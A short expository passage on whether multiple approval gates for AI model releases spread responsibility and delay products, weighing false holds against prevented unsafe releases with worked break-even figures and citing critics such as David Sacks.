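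One objection to adding gates is that they spread responsibility until nobody feels answerable for the result. The experiment in which people monitoring together found 25% fewer failures supports this. Gates also delay useful products. Five gates that each hold 5% of acceptable releases would together hold 23%. CBS News quotes some critics of an AI slowdown who say restrictions could let China overtake the United States. The investor David Sacks argues that AI companies should manage safety risks themselves.

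The objection is convincing for minor updates, where requiring two approvals nearly triples the harm from errors compared with letting the senior reviewer overturn holds. It is much weaker for dangerous models, where a second approval can prevent far more harm than the delay causes. A developer can limit the loss of responsibility by naming one person for each risk and one for the final decision. It should also remove gates that prevent too little harm to justify their false holds. If an unsafe release is 200 times as bad as a false hold, a gate that adds 5 false holds per hundred releases is worthwhile if it stops at least one more unsafe release in every 4,000 releases. If an unsafe release is only 20 times as bad, the gate has to stop one in every 400. Seeded cases can show whether a gate catches anything that the others miss or only adds delay.
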